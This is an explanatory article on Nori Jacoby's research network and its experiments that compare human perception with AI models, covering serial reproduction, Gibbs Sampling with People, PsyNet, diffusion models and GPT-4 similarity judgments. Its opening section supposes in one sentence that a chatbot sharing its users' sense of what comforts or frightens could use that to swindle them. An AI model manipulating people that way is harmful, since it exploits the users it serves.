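# Nori Jacoby's research network and its part in human–machine alignment research

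## The people, the two laboratories and their shared software

Nori Jacoby is a computational cognitive scientist who studies how experience and culture shape perception, especially of music. He is an assistant professor of psychology at Cornell University, where he runs the Cornell Computational Cognition Lab (CoCoCo). He previously led the Computational Auditory Perception group at the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics in Frankfurt. He and a network of collaborators design experiments in which people carry out the steps of an algorithm, and they combine many small responses into a map of how the participants perceive something. Since 2022, members of the network have also worked with large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, and compared them with people.

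That comparison concerns representational alignment, the degree to which two systems, such as a person and a model, internally organise the same things in the same way. If a listener hears two sisters and a stranger speak, and the sisters sound alike to her, a model aligned with her in this sense would also place the sisters close together and the stranger further away. Value alignment, which most people have in mind when they worry about AI alignment, is the degree to which an AI system pursues what people want or ought to want. A system can have either kind of alignment without the other. A chatbot that shares its users' sense of which words comfort and which frighten could use it to swindle them. A pocket calculator does what its owner wants, but nothing inside it resembles the owner's idea of a number. Jacoby's experiments measure representations, and connecting them to values requires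 a further argument.

### From Jerusalem to Frankfurt to Cornell

Jacoby studied mathematics and physics at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and completed a doctorate in computational neuroscience there in 2014. His supervisors were Naftali Tishby and Merav Ahissar, according to *Nori Jacoby*, his profile on a Springer Nature site for researchers. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' page *Dr. Nori Jacoby* lists three later posts: a postdoctoral fellowship in Josh McDermott's laboratory at MIT from 2014 to 2016, a visiting fellowship in Tom Griffiths's laboratory at Berkeley in 2016, and a Presidential Scholarship in Society and Neuroscience at Columbia University until 2018. With McDermott, who studies hearing, he developed a way to extract people's expectations about rhythm. With Griffiths, who models human judgment as probabilistic inference, he had published a paper by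 2017.

In Frankfurt, Jacoby built a group that sought to improve on ordinary behavioural experiments. These use simplified stimuli that vary along one dimension and, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Research Group Computational Auditory Perception*, "typically produce an impoverished understanding of human perception". The group instead used adaptive sampling, in which each new stimulus depends on the response to the previous one. It combined this with fieldwork outside the industrialised countries and experiments on how social structure shapes culture.

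Jacoby announced on 29 May 2023 that he would join Cornell's psychology department in autumn 2024 and that the Frankfurt group would continue through 2025, a planned overlap of about a year. A Cornell press release of 20 September 2024, *Empowering online communities with NSF grant*, identifies him as assistant professor of psychology, so he moved on schedule. The institute now lists the Frankfurt group among its former groups. The research programme changed little with the move, and Jacoby's recruiting notice, *PhD and Postdoctoral Opportunities at the COCOCO lab at Cornell*, describes the same mixture of machine learning, massive online experiments and global fieldwork. At Cornell there is more work on collective behaviour, through a grant shared with Princeton, the City University of New York and the University of California, Davis, and there are more experiments with AI agents.

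### Seven collaborators

The Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* for Jacoby lists publications with all seven people who recur in this work. Co-authorship is weak evidence of who trained whom, though, and the documented relationships differ a good deal.

Raja Marjieh is the clearest example of someone who moved between the laboratories. A physicist by training, he managed the Frankfurt lab under Jacoby from 2019 to 2021 and then began a doctorate in psychology at Princeton, advised by Griffiths, according to his curriculum vitae. He writes on his website that he collaborates closely with the Cornell lab. Marjieh was due to start a research fellowship at Harvard's Kempner Institute in September 2026, according to *People*, the staff list of Ilia Sucholutsky's laboratory.

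Peter Harrison and Manuel Anglada-Tort are alumni of the Frankfurt group. Harrison left for a lectureship in music and science at Cambridge that began in September 2021, and he was still there in 2026. Anglada-Tort is now a lecturer in psychology at Goldsmiths, University of London, where he directs the master's course in music, mind and brain, according to the Centre for Music and Science's *Manuel Anglada-Tort*. *Large-scale iterated singing experiments reveal oral transmission mechanisms underlying music evolution* (Anglada-Tort, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) lists Jacoby in its author credits as the project's supervisor, which is a narrower role than supervising a doctorate.

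Harin Lee, another author of the singing study, was a doctoral student of Marc Schönwiesner at the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences in Leipzig and a visiting researcher in Jacoby's group, according to IMPRS NeuroCom's *Harin Lee* page. He now holds a research fellowship at King's College, Cambridge, where he plans to study rhythm in music and speech from tens of thousands of radio stations, according to the college's *Harin Lee* page. Pol van Rijn was a doctoral student at the Frankfurt institute, but in its Department of Neuroscience rather than Jacoby's group, according to the Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* for him. His documented ties to Jacoby are joint papers and software.

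Sucholutsky is a computer scientist who is a faculty fellow and assistant professor at New York University's Center for Data Science and will later take up an appointment at Purdue. He counts Jacoby's laboratory among his collaborators. He was first author of *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (2023), whose thirty authors include Jacoby, Marjieh and Griffiths.

Griffiths's role differs from that of the other six. He worked on the joint papers as a senior collaborator, not as Jacoby's student. He hosted Jacoby at Berkeley and now runs his own laboratory at Princeton, and much of the theory in this work began with him and his earlier co-authors.

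### Serial reproduction, in taps and in song

To find out whether a model represents rhythms or colours as people do, researchers first need to know how people represent them. Asking people directly works badly, because few can say what they expect of a rhythm. Jacoby told MIT News, in *How the brain perceives rhythm*, that he wanted to read minds "without requiring people to introspect or verbalize anything".

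He used a method similar to the children's game of telephone. In a transmission chain, one participant's response becomes the next participant's stimulus, and in the version called serial reproduction, each participant tries to copy that stimulus. The copies are never perfect and their errors are systematic, so biases that the participants share accumulate along the chain. A researcher can also run the chain with a single participant, who repeatedly copies his or her own copies.

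The reason for expecting the chain to reveal anything is a piece of probability theory, which Griffiths and Michael Kalish published in 2007. Call the rhythm x and the listener's noisy impression of it y. The listener has a prior, p(x), meaning a sense of which rhythms are likely before hearing anything. Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y).

Suppose the listener taps a rhythm drawn from this distribution, and that rhythm becomes the next stimulus. If the rhythms going into a round follow the prior, p(x), the impressions follow p(y), and the rhythms coming out follow the sum over y of p(x | y) p(y), which is p(x) again. If a chain starts from a random rhythm instead, the distribution of its rhythms approaches the prior under mild conditions, so the last rhythms from many such chains are in effect samples from the prior. The argument assumes that every participant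 has the same fixed prior and that each response depends only on the stimulus just heard.

Jacoby and McDermott (2017) applied this to tapping in *Integer Ratio Priors on Musical Rhythm Revealed Cross-culturally by Iterated Reproduction*. American students heard a random pattern, tapped it back, heard their own taps and tapped again. After five rounds, the patterns settled near ratios of small whole numbers that are common in Western music, such as 1:1:2. Ratios that are just as simple but rare in that music, such as 2:3:2, did not appear. Musicians and non-musicians gave similar results. The Tsimane, an Amazonian people in Bolivia with little exposure to Western music, also produced whole-number ratios but favoured different ones, which matched the few records of their own music.

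Results from two societies are weak evidence for a claim about humans in general. Jacoby, Polak and colleagues repeated the procedure with 39 groups in 15 countries (*Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, 2024). Every group had peaks at small-integer ratios, but the weight on each ratio varied between groups and often followed local musical practice. Imprecise tapping is unlikely to explain these results, because musicians tap much more precisely than other people yet produce similar distributions.

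Singing makes the same procedure harder to run and the results harder to interpret. Anglada-Tort, Harrison, Lee and Jacoby followed 3,424 melodies as they passed between 1,797 online participants in the United States and India, over twelve experiments. Each participant heard a short sequence of tones and sang it back. Software extracted the sung pitches, synthesised a new melody from them, shifted it into the next singer's range and played it to that singer. The researchers drew the starting melodies at random from a continuous range of pitch intervals, so the design did not assume the Western scale or any other.

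In the main experiment, 188 Americans carried 590 three-tone melodies through ten generations. The random tones became much more like song. The share of leaps larger than seven semitones (a perfect fifth) fell from 36 per cent to 12 per cent, a few intervals came to dominate, and the melodies became easier to copy. Five-tone melodies, flat on average at the start, developed an arched contour. When the number of tones was free to change, the longest melodies almost disappeared and lengths of six or seven tones became the most common. Small intervals, few pitches and arched contours are common in music across the world, so the experiment offers a mechanism for a pattern scholars had already documented.

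It is less clear here than in the tapping work how much of this comes from the mind. When participants copied a two-tone interval with a slider instead of the voice, the chains drifted towards leaps of about an octave rather than towards small steps. Singing itself evidently favours small steps, although Anglada-Tort and colleagues acknowledge that a slider has its own biases. Memory also had an effect, as intervals were about two semitones smaller than in the control condition when participants heard five or ten seconds of distracting tones before singing.

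The finding with the widest consequences is that structure emerged faster, and results were more alike across chains, when melodies passed from singer to singer than when each singer copied only their own productions. The American and Indian results also differed more in the chains of many singers. They were 0.17 apart in those chains and 0.05 apart in the solitary ones, on a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical.

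If the 2007 theory held exactly, both kinds of chain would have ended in the same place. They did not, either because the singers did not share a prior or because earlier trials influenced later ones. Anglada-Tort and colleagues could not rule out either explanation. The last generation of a chain depends on both the participants' biases and how the experimenter connected them. Comparing a machine's chain with a human one requires matching the connections as well as the task.

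### PsyNet

Ordinary survey software handles an experiment like this badly, because the tenth singer's melody does not exist until the ninth has sung. Hundreds of chains also have to advance at once, with participants who arrive when they please and need to be paid. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *PsyNet* explains that existing tools such as jsPsych and PsychoPy suited single participants but offered little for large interactive studies, so the Frankfurt group began to write its own. PsyNet is a Python package for large online experiments in which trials and participants can depend on one another. It is built on Dallinger, an open-source project that Jordan Suchow, Tom Morgan and Griffiths started, so the software, like the theory, comes partly from Griffiths's circle.

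Harrison, Marjieh and colleagues (2020) still called PsyNet "under-development" in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, a paper on a method in which participants adjust stimuli with a slider. PsyNet's own description lists Harrison, Frank Höger, van Rijn and Jacoby as its main developers. Harrison (2023) presented the singing study as one of the projects the software had made possible.

A researcher writes the experiment as code and launches it with a single command. PsyNet then sets up the server, either the laboratory's own or a rented one, and recruits participants through online marketplaces for paid tasks, such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants need only a web browser. PsyNet also monitors data quality and handles payment.

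*Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) describes how PsyNet's parts fit together. A "node" stores the information from which the software builds a trial, and a "trial" joins one task, one participant and one response. A "trial maker" selects the node that each participant receives. The nodes are a list of stimuli in a fixed experiment, but they form a growing network in a transmission chain. For example, one node holds a melody, a participant sings it back, and the result becomes the node for the next generation. PsyNet can also run a whole experiment with functions that simulate participants' responses, so that researchers can find faults before they pay anyone.

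This division into parts lets a method move between laboratories. A written description of a chain experiment seldom covers everything that affects the outcome, such as what happens to a chain when a participant drops out halfway. A laboratory that starts from the original code gets those details too, and can replace the sound with a picture, or the singing with a slider, without changing the rest.

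Gautheron and colleagues, who work at Missouri, Cornell and Cambridge, ran a small demonstration using trivia questions with 200 participants. In one experiment, the software chose the questions that would reveal most about each participant's knowledge, and needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer questions than a fixed test. In the other, it searched for the question that best separates people with and without a college education, and identified it up to three times as accurately as a fixed design. Both experiments used the same PsyNet code, with the statistical calculations in a separate module.

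Its makers also teach the package to outsiders, for instance in a tutorial at a music information retrieval conference (PsyNet, 2025). Its spread beyond the network is harder to establish, because Jacoby co-authored nearly all the applications that Gautheron and colleagues cite. The best evidence for its portability therefore comes from people who already knew one another. Users of the package also share blind spots, because recruiting through the same online marketplaces reaches the same sort of participant. Jacoby and colleagues note that the students and online recruits in their rhythm study had musical experience closer to that of typical Western listeners than other groups in the same countries had. A model that matches such a sample may not match people in general.

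## Gibbs Sampling with People

Serial reproduction works only for things a person can copy in one attempt. A listener can tap back a short rhythm, but few people could redraw a face from memory, and even a perfect copy would not show what makes a face look serious. To study impressions such as "lavender", "sad" or "trustworthy", Jacoby's group adapted another method of running an algorithm with participants. Griffiths had helped invent that method more than a decade earlier.

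### Choosing between two stimuli

A researcher who wants to know what people count as a giraffe could draw thousands of animals at random and ask about each one, but if the animals vary in many ways at once, almost none will look like a giraffe. Statisticians have the same problem when sampling from complicated probability distributions, and they often use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to solve it. The algorithm starts at an arbitrary point, then repeatedly proposes a random change and accepts or rejects it by a rule that favours more probable points. After many steps, it visits each region in proportion to that region's probability.

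Sanborn and Griffiths (2007), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, gave the accept-or-reject step to human participants. In their method, MCMCP for short, a participant sees the current stimulus, x, and a proposed one, x\*, and learns that one of the two comes from a category c. The participant picks one, and it becomes the current stimulus. Suppose the participant has no reason in advance to favour either stimulus, and thinks that things outside the category are about equally likely to look like x or x\*. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that x\* is the category member:

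p(x\* | c) / [p(x\* | c) + p(x | c)].

If a participant chooses x\* with exactly this probability, their choices follow a valid MCMC acceptance rule. A proposal three times as probable as the current stimulus would be chosen 75 per cent of the time. The stimuli in the chain eventually become samples from p(x | c), which represents the participant's idea of the category.

Sanborn and Griffiths tested this on a category they had taught the participants, so they knew its true distribution. Ocean fish could have any height within a range, while the heights of fish from a fish farm followed a bell curve. Participants then repeatedly chose which of two fish came from the farm. For the 40 people in the analysis, the chains recovered the average height well but overestimated the spread. Sanborn and Griffiths excluded eight others because their chains never crossed, a sign that the chains had not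 settled. A second experiment used stick figures that varied in nine dimensions. One participant's chains for giraffes, horses, cats and dogs settled in different regions, and the average figure in each region looked like the right animal.

The method is slow, however, because each choice between two stimuli yields at most one bit of information. The researcher also has to set the size of the proposed changes. If they are too small, the chain takes very long to reach the right region, and if they are too large, it cannot settle there precisely. The derivation also requires people to choose stimuli in proportion to their probability, when the sensible strategy is always to pick the likelier one. Finally, the derivation makes sense for categories such as "giraffe" but not for matters of degree such as pleasantness.

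Sanborn and Griffiths ended by suggesting that Gibbs sampling, a different sampling algorithm, might also work if someone found "a clever method for inducing people to sample". The Frankfurt group supplied one in 2020 in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, whose eight authors include Harrison, Marjieh, van Rijn, Anglada-Tort and Jacoby, but not Griffiths. The paper is therefore an early case of an idea moving from his circle to Frankfurt. Software also links the two groups. Dallinger, the platform on which PsyNet is built, includes a demonstration of MCMCP that repeats a later version of the animal experiment, according to Dallinger's *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* page.

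### One slider at a time

A Gibbs sampler changes one dimension of a stimulus at a time. It draws a new value for that dimension from those that are plausible given the values of all the other dimensions, rather than proposing a change and then accepting or rejecting it. In Gibbs Sampling with People (GSP), participants make the draw with a slider.

To find a colour that matches a word such as "lavender", the computer starts with a random colour, perhaps a dark green, stored as three numbers for hue, saturation and lightness. The first participant moves a slider that changes only the hue until the colour best matches the word, perhaps at a dark purple. The second participant starts from that purple and adjusts the saturation, and the third adjusts the lightness. The fourth returns to the hue and the cycle continues, so each participant only compares colours that differ in one dimension.

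The mathematics comes from the economics of choice. Each slider position i has a utility, ℓᵢ, which measures how well it fits the word. The participant perceives this utility with some random noise added and picks the position that seems best. The noise covers imperfect perception and wandering attention, as well as differences between people. If it is independent from one position to the next and follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then

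p(choose i) = exp(γℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γℓⱼ),

or, more briefly, p(choose i) ∝ exp(γ · utility). The number γ is large when there is little noise.

Suppose the slider has three positions with utilities 0, 1 and 2. At γ = 1, the three exponentials are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, which add up to 11.1, so people choose the positions about 9, 24 and 67 per cent of the time. At γ = 3, the figures are about 0.2, 5 and 95 per cent. With no noise, people would always choose the third position.

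Each answer is therefore a draw from the distribution of one dimension given the others, which is what a Gibbs sampler needs. After many rounds, the chain visits stimuli in proportion to exp(γ · utility) over the whole space. The researcher does not have to set a step size, and a slider with 25 positions, like the one in the group's speech experiment, can give up to 4.6 bits of information per answer. With only two positions, the formula reduces to the choice rule of MCMCP, so the same derivation also removes MCMCP's theoretical problem. People always pick what seems best to them, and the noise makes their choices look like draws from a distribution.

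Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful. Neighbouring slider positions look almost alike, so their noise is probably similar rather than independent, and participants may not try every position. Harrison, Marjieh and colleagues expect the untried positions to matter little, because people concentrate on the useful part of the slider, but they leave the noise problem to a future version of the model.

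Noise keeps a chain exploring the full range of lavenders. A researcher who wants only the best example can reduce the noise by giving the same slider to several people and passing on the average of their answers. If the three positions in the example are numbered 1, 2 and 3, single answers at γ = 1 average about 2.6 with a standard deviation of 0.65, so a fair number land on position 1. The average of ten people's answers has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.2, so it will practically never fall near 1. The chain then moves each dimension towards a favoured value, which is closer to optimisation than to sampling.

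An average can still miss the best position, and it can be far off when people favour two separate values. If half the participants set a musical interval to five semitones and half to seven, the average is six, a harsh interval that neither half wanted. The group therefore also tried passing on the peak of the distribution of answers. For faces, this worked no better than the average, apparently because the answers at each step formed a single cluster.

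### Testing the method on colours

The 2020 paper covers 25 experiments with 5,178 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The most careful of them compare GSP with MCMCP on the colours of eight words: chocolate, cloud, eggshell, grass, lavender, lemon, strawberry and sunset. In these, 422 people chose colours using MCMCP, plain GSP, or GSP with ten answers averaged at each step. For every word and method, five chains started from random colours and ran for 30 steps. Another 322 people then rated how well each colour matched its word, on a scale from 1 to 4.

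Plain GSP reached higher ratings than MCMCP and did so sooner, and averaging raised the ratings further. Many MCMCP colours had little to do with their word even late in the chains.

The group then looked for ways in which the comparison might be unfair to MCMCP:

- A slider takes longer to use than a two-way choice, but plain GSP was still ahead for the same amount of participants' time.
- Five different step sizes made little difference. With small steps, chains often never approached the right colour, and with large ones they could not refine it.
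- Three wordings of the question gave results that looked much the same.
- Combining ten people's choices at each MCMCP step helped only a little, since ten votes still select one of two colours.
- Averaging the later colours of all the chains for a word improved MCMCP, but it still missed chocolate, eggshell and lavender.

One objection is that the ratings reward typical examples and so penalise a method that faithfully explores unusual ones. To check this, the group asked people to rate 4,000 random colours, which gave an independent measure of how well each region of the colour space fits each word. MCMCP had extra peaks in the wrong places, such as red for grass and blue for lemon, and faithful exploration does not explain them.

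This is strong evidence for colour, which has only three dimensions, all easy to see. Harrison, Marjieh and colleagues accept that MCMCP may work better in some other domain. Averaging also required 312 participants, compared with 53 for plain GSP, and for the same total time plain GSP did better over the first few steps.

### Voices, chords and faces

The speech experiment started from recordings of three sentences with neutral meanings. Participants adjusted seven features of the voice, including speed, pitch and hoarseness, to make the speaker sound angry, happy or sad. Sad speech became slow, with a narrow range of pitch. Happy speech became fast and high, and angry speech became fast and low, with a falling pitch. Earlier research had found much the same, but mostly from recordings of actors, who may exaggerate. Each of the 110 participants ran their own chains, and repeating the experiment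 with chains that passed between participants gave similar results, although the two arrangements had given different results in the singing study.

In the chord experiment, 134 people adjusted two tones above a bass note to make the combination as pleasant as possible. The tones could take any pitch, including those between the keys of a piano, but the answers clustered at whole semitones, with peaks at familiar chords such as the major triad and dips at intervals of one and six semitones. The chains kept jumping between peaks, as a sampler should, instead of settling on one. Most of the participants were American or Indian, and the preference for consonant chords varies between cultures, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

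Faces vary along too many dimensions to give each one a slider. The group therefore used StyleGAN, a neural network that generates realistic faces from a long list of numbers, and made a slider for each of the ten combinations of those numbers along which the faces varied most. The 293 American participants adjusted faces to look attractive, fun, intelligent, serious, trustworthy or youthful, and the average of five answers went to the next step. After one round of the ten sliders, other people usually agreed that the face fitted the word, although "trustworthy" remained difficult.

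These faces reflect the generator as well as the participants. The group asked people to describe StyleGAN's training photographs, its random output and the faces from the GSP chains. Men looked somewhat older than women in the photographs, and the gap was wider in StyleGAN's output. Men were also more likely to wear glasses and formal clothes, and women to smile. Suppose participants associate glasses with intelligence but have no opinion on whether men or women are cleverer. When they move a slider towards glasses, the face also tends to become male, so a chain for "intelligent" can drift towards men. The final face therefore does not show whether a stereotype came from the participants or from the photographs.

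Partly for this reason, Harrison, Marjieh and colleagues warned researchers not to use GSP's output to train or tune machine-learning systems unless they make it absolutely clear that the system serves to study human stereotypes and not objective truths. GSP shows what participants believe a trustworthy or intelligent face looks like, which is not evidence of who is trustworthy or intelligent. A company that trained hiring software on GSP's "intelligent" faces, for example, would build the prejudices of both the participants and the face generator into its hiring decisions.

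### Teaching people's expectations to machines

In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) trained AI agents on samples from GSP, though harmless ones. Marjieh and Griffiths were among the ten authors, and Jacoby was not. The stimuli were four-by-four boards of red or white tiles, which allow 65,536 patterns. A participant saw a board with one tile covered and guessed its colour, on the understanding that a very simple rule had produced the board. The completed board then went to another participant with a different tile covered. Because a tile has only two values, participants chose a colour instead of moving a slider, but the procedure was otherwise the same, with 16 dimensions. The researchers kept the 500 boards that appeared most often, since these are the ones people find most natural.

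They also needed boards with similar statistics that did not come from people. They trained a small neural network to predict the covered tile on the human boards with over 99 per cent accuracy, then ran the chain again with the network in place of the participants. A network that matched people's guesses perfectly would have reproduced the human boards, so the differences between the two sets must come largely from places where its predictions differed from people's guesses, perhaps on boards unlike any in its training data.

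The test was a game in which the player uncovers all the red tiles while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on the human boards than on the machine-made ones. An agent trained only on human boards did better on the machine-made ones, so it had evidently learned something other than what people know. Kumar and colleagues then trained further agents that had to predict a numerical summary of people's verbal descriptions of the board while playing the game. These agents did better than the original on human boards and worse on machine-made ones, which is the human pattern. Descriptions that only listed the positions of the red tiles did not have this effect. Short computer programs for drawing the boards did, but the effect was clear only when the programs could reuse shared parts. The change apparently came from abstraction, such as calling a pattern a "U shape".

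The agents got worse on machine-made boards, which shows that they acquired people's particular expectations and did not simply become better players. GSP made this test possible by sampling those expectations to produce the human boards used for comparison. It is still unknown whether the result extends beyond 16 tiles.

### Running the samplers on GPT-4

In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) repeated the colour experiment for six of the eight words, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the participant. Griffiths was the only member of the network on the project, although the human data came from Frankfurt. GPT-4 received each colour as three numbers. In the MCMC version it chose between two colours, and in the Gibbs version it filled in one missing number. The researchers also asked it directly for the colour of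 each object, and had it say yes or no to random colours.

The Gibbs chains typically settled within ten steps, and the MCMC chains took longest, as they had with people. But the MCMC samples came closest to the human distribution for four of the six words, while the Gibbs samples did so only for eggshell. The methods' ranking in the human experiments did not hold for GPT-4, possibly because a person sees the colour change while moving the slider, whereas GPT-4 had to supply a number without seeing anything.

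How close GPT-4 came to people is harder to judge. Zhu and colleagues used a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Of their 24 comparisons, 19 gave a distance above 0.9, and the lowest was 0.80. These values would normally indicate very poor agreement, but the calculation divided the colour space into 1,800 cells, and the averaged human chains contained only about 150 colours per word. With so few points, two sets can fall in different cells even when their colours look alike. The human answers were also averaged over several people, which narrows their distribution, while GPT-4's were not. The distances are a reasonable way to rank the methods but weak evidence about GPT-4's representational alignment with people.

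### Image generators as a game of telephone

Jacoby did take part in the next project, with Marjieh, Sucholutsky, Griffiths and Thomas Langlois. Their 2023 paper, *Analyzing Diffusion as Serial Reproduction*, used the theory of human transmission chains to explain how diffusion models work. These AI models, which include the image generator Stable Diffusion, train on pictures to which a computer has added noise step by step, and learn to undo each step. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time.

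The central analogy is between this removal of noise and serial reproduction, in which a participant reconstructs a stimulus from a noisy impression. An ideal diffusion model does the same at every step:

p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) ∝ q(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) q(xₜ₋₁).

Here xₜ is the noisier picture and xₜ₋₁ is the cleaner one. The first term on the right describes the noise, and the second is the model's prior for pictures at that stage. Serial reproduction is a form of Gibbs sampling because the chain alternates between sampling an impression given the stimulus and sampling a stimulus given the impression.

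The analogy explains why diffusion models work with very different kinds of noise, which had puzzled engineers because the standard theory often assumed noise with a bell-curve distribution. In serial reproduction, a chain approaches the participants' prior whatever the type of noise, as long as any stimulus can eventually lead to any other. The two cases differ in that participants keep the same prior throughout, while a diffusion model has a new one at each level of noise. Marjieh and colleagues showed that the diffusion process still ends close to the true distribution of pictures if each step changes the distribution only slightly.

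In simulations with a spiral-shaped distribution, the process recovered the spiral with each of three types of noise. The researchers tried between 2 and 100 steps, and the error fell as they added steps until it levelled off. Neural networks trained on small images also tended to produce better pictures with more steps. These results concern the procedure that people and diffusion models share, but the two could still have entirely different priors.

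### From sampling to asking the best question

By 2024, the two groups were writing together about the whole approach. In *New Behavioral Paradigms for Characterizing Representations*, Marjieh calls it "Algorithms with People" and lists a book chapter on it by Griffiths, Sanborn, Marjieh, Langlois, Jing Xu and Jacoby. PsyNet now includes ready-made versions of MCMCP and GSP. Gautheron and colleagues list applications of these methods to chords, speech, the character of voices and visual aesthetics.

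Gautheron's own project, with Jacoby and Harrison, has a different aim. In a GSP chain, only the current stimulus shapes the next trial. The trivia experiments in *Active Inference with People* instead used a statistical model of all the answers so far, and the software chose the question d with the highest value of

EIG(d) + U(d),

where EIG, the expected information gain, is the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty, and U measures how desirable the likely outcome is. When the researcher only wants to learn something, U is zero.

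This suits a researcher who already knows what to ask, such as how much a participant knows about the solar system, and can write down a model of how people answer. GSP requires many trials to produce a distribution, but it can reveal peaks that nobody thought to look for, and the researcher has to supply only a word and a set of sliders.

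## Comparing human and machine similarity judgments

The sampling experiments left it unclear how closely GPT-4's colours matched people's. Similarity judgments are easier to compare. The researcher gives people and the model the same pairs of stimuli, asks how alike the stimuli in each pair are, and compares the answers pair by pair.

### From ratings to a map

A full table of similarity ratings shows much more than a single rating about how someone organises a set of things. For example, a listener who rates the violin as close to the cello and far from the trumpet is evidently not sorting instruments by how high they play. The table contains only relations between stimuli, so researchers can make one for a person, a brain region or a neural network and then correlate the tables, even though the three are physically different.

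A table of several hundred numbers is hard to read. Multidimensional scaling turns it into a map on which similar items lie close together. The researcher first converts each similarity into a dissimilarity, dᵢⱼ, and a computer then looks for positions xᵢ that make the distances on the map match these values as closely as possible, for instance by minimising

Σᵢ<ⱼ (dᵢⱼ − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖)².

If A and B are one unit apart, B and C are one unit apart, and A and C are two units apart, the three points lie on a straight line. If A and C are also one unit apart, the points form a triangle, and the map needs a second dimension. The shape of the map can therefore reveal a structure that nobody asked the participants about.

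The drawback of collecting similarity ratings for every pair of stimuli is the number required. A set of n stimuli contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 video clips make 4,950 pairs, or 24,750 ratings at five per pair. If participants instead describe each clip in words, ten captions per clip make 1,000 captions. For 1,000 clips, the pairwise method needs about 2.5 million ratings, while the captioning method needs 10,000 captions. Writing a caption takes longer than giving a rating, but not nearly long enough to offset the difference in number.

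### Descriptions in place of ratings

In *Words Are All You Need?* (2022), Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues tested whether descriptions could replace similarity ratings. Five of Jacoby's seven main collaborators worked on the paper, with Marjieh, van Rijn and Sucholutsky as equal first authors and Griffiths and Jacoby as equal senior authors. The stimuli were pictures of animals, furniture and vegetables, recordings of actors speaking neutral sentences with different emotions, and short videos of human activities. Ratings for the pictures already existed. For the rest, 1,492 participants in the United States rated pairs, wrote captions or supplied tags in experiments run on PsyNet.

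The group compared three ways of predicting the human ratings. Perception-only methods used 611 neural networks trained on images, sound or video. Each network turned a stimulus into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the group used the angle between two embeddings to measure similarity. Most text-based methods compared embeddings of the captions or tags in the same way, though some counted shared words. Combined methods, which the group called "stacked", joined the embedding of a stimulus to the embedding of its description.

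The group built the Sequential Transmission Evaluation Pipeline, or STEP-Tag, to collect the tags through a transmission chain. The first participant watches a video and types a tag, such as "picking". The next participant watches the same video, rates the tag from one to five stars or flags it as irrelevant, and can add another. The results pass to a third participant, and so on, usually for at least ten rounds. The software removes a tag once more than two people have flagged it.

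For the videos, similarities computed from the final tags correlated with human ratings at .74, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The same calculation gave .44 for tags from the first round, and the dataset's own category labels reached .64 at best. The first round contains tags from only one person per video, so some of the improvement may come from asking more people rather than from letting them see one another's tags.

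Combined methods came closest to the human ratings for images, sound and video, followed by text-based methods and then perception-only methods. The combined methods came near the inter-rater reliability, but no method reached it. Inter-rater reliability is how well one half of the human raters predicts the other half, and it serves as an approximate ceiling for a model's score. Larger image models tended to match people better (a correlation of .39 between size and score). Accuracy at classifying photographs had a weaker correlation with the score (.26), and some excellent classifiers, such as BEiT, matched people poorly.

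Combining descriptions with perceptual models helped, so the two evidently capture partly different things. The advantage of text over perception is harder to interpret. In the audio experiment, participants rated how similar the speakers' emotions were, and caption writers had to describe those same emotions. Most of the audio networks had no such guidance toward emotion, and may have placed two recordings close together because the voices sounded alike. Text might well have done worse if participants had rated the similarity of the sounds.

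### Six kinds of sensation

If people's descriptions of things predict how they perceive them, a language model trained on enough descriptions might predict perception without new ones. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Marjieh, Jacoby and Griffiths conceived the project, Sucholutsky ran the experiments on the models, and Marjieh and van Rijn ran those on people. A journal published the study in 2024, but it used models available in early 2023, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

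Each prompt first described the data in a sentence, for instance that people had compared pairs of colours, and asked for a similarity rating between 0 and 1. It then gave three example pairs with their human ratings, mainly so that the model would answer with a number, and a final pair with the rating left blank. The researchers asked about every pair ten times, always with the same three examples, and averaged the answers.

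| Sensation | Stimuli for people | What the model received | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones across two octaves | Frequencies in hertz | .92 (GPT-4) |
| Loudness | 8 tones | Levels in decibels | .89 (GPT-3.5) |
| Colour | 14 colours | Numerical colour codes | .89 (GPT-4) |
| Consonants | 16 recorded sounds | Phonetic symbols | .57 (GPT-4) |
| Taste | 10 flavours | Names, such as "quinine" | .54 (GPT-3.5) |
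| Timbre | 12 instruments | Names, such as "oboe" | .42 (GPT-3.5) |

The three highest correlations are for stimuli that the model received as numbers. The loudness result is rather unimpressive, because the tones ranged from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels and subtracting one level from the other would probably predict the human data well too. The human data for loudness, colour, taste and timbre also came from earlier publications, which could have been in the models' training data. The group collected new data for pitch and consonants, so those results are the least likely to be affected by this problem.

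Inter-rater reliability was measured only for pitch (.90) and consonants (.46). GPT-4 exceeded both figures, and Marjieh and colleagues concluded that it performed on a par with people. A model can exceed the reliability because that figure compares two noisy sets of human ratings. A model with no noise of its own can score as high as the square root of the reliability, about .95 for pitch and .68 for consonants. GPT-4 therefore predicted the average rating about as well as another group of raters would have, but it still had room to improve, particularly for consonants.

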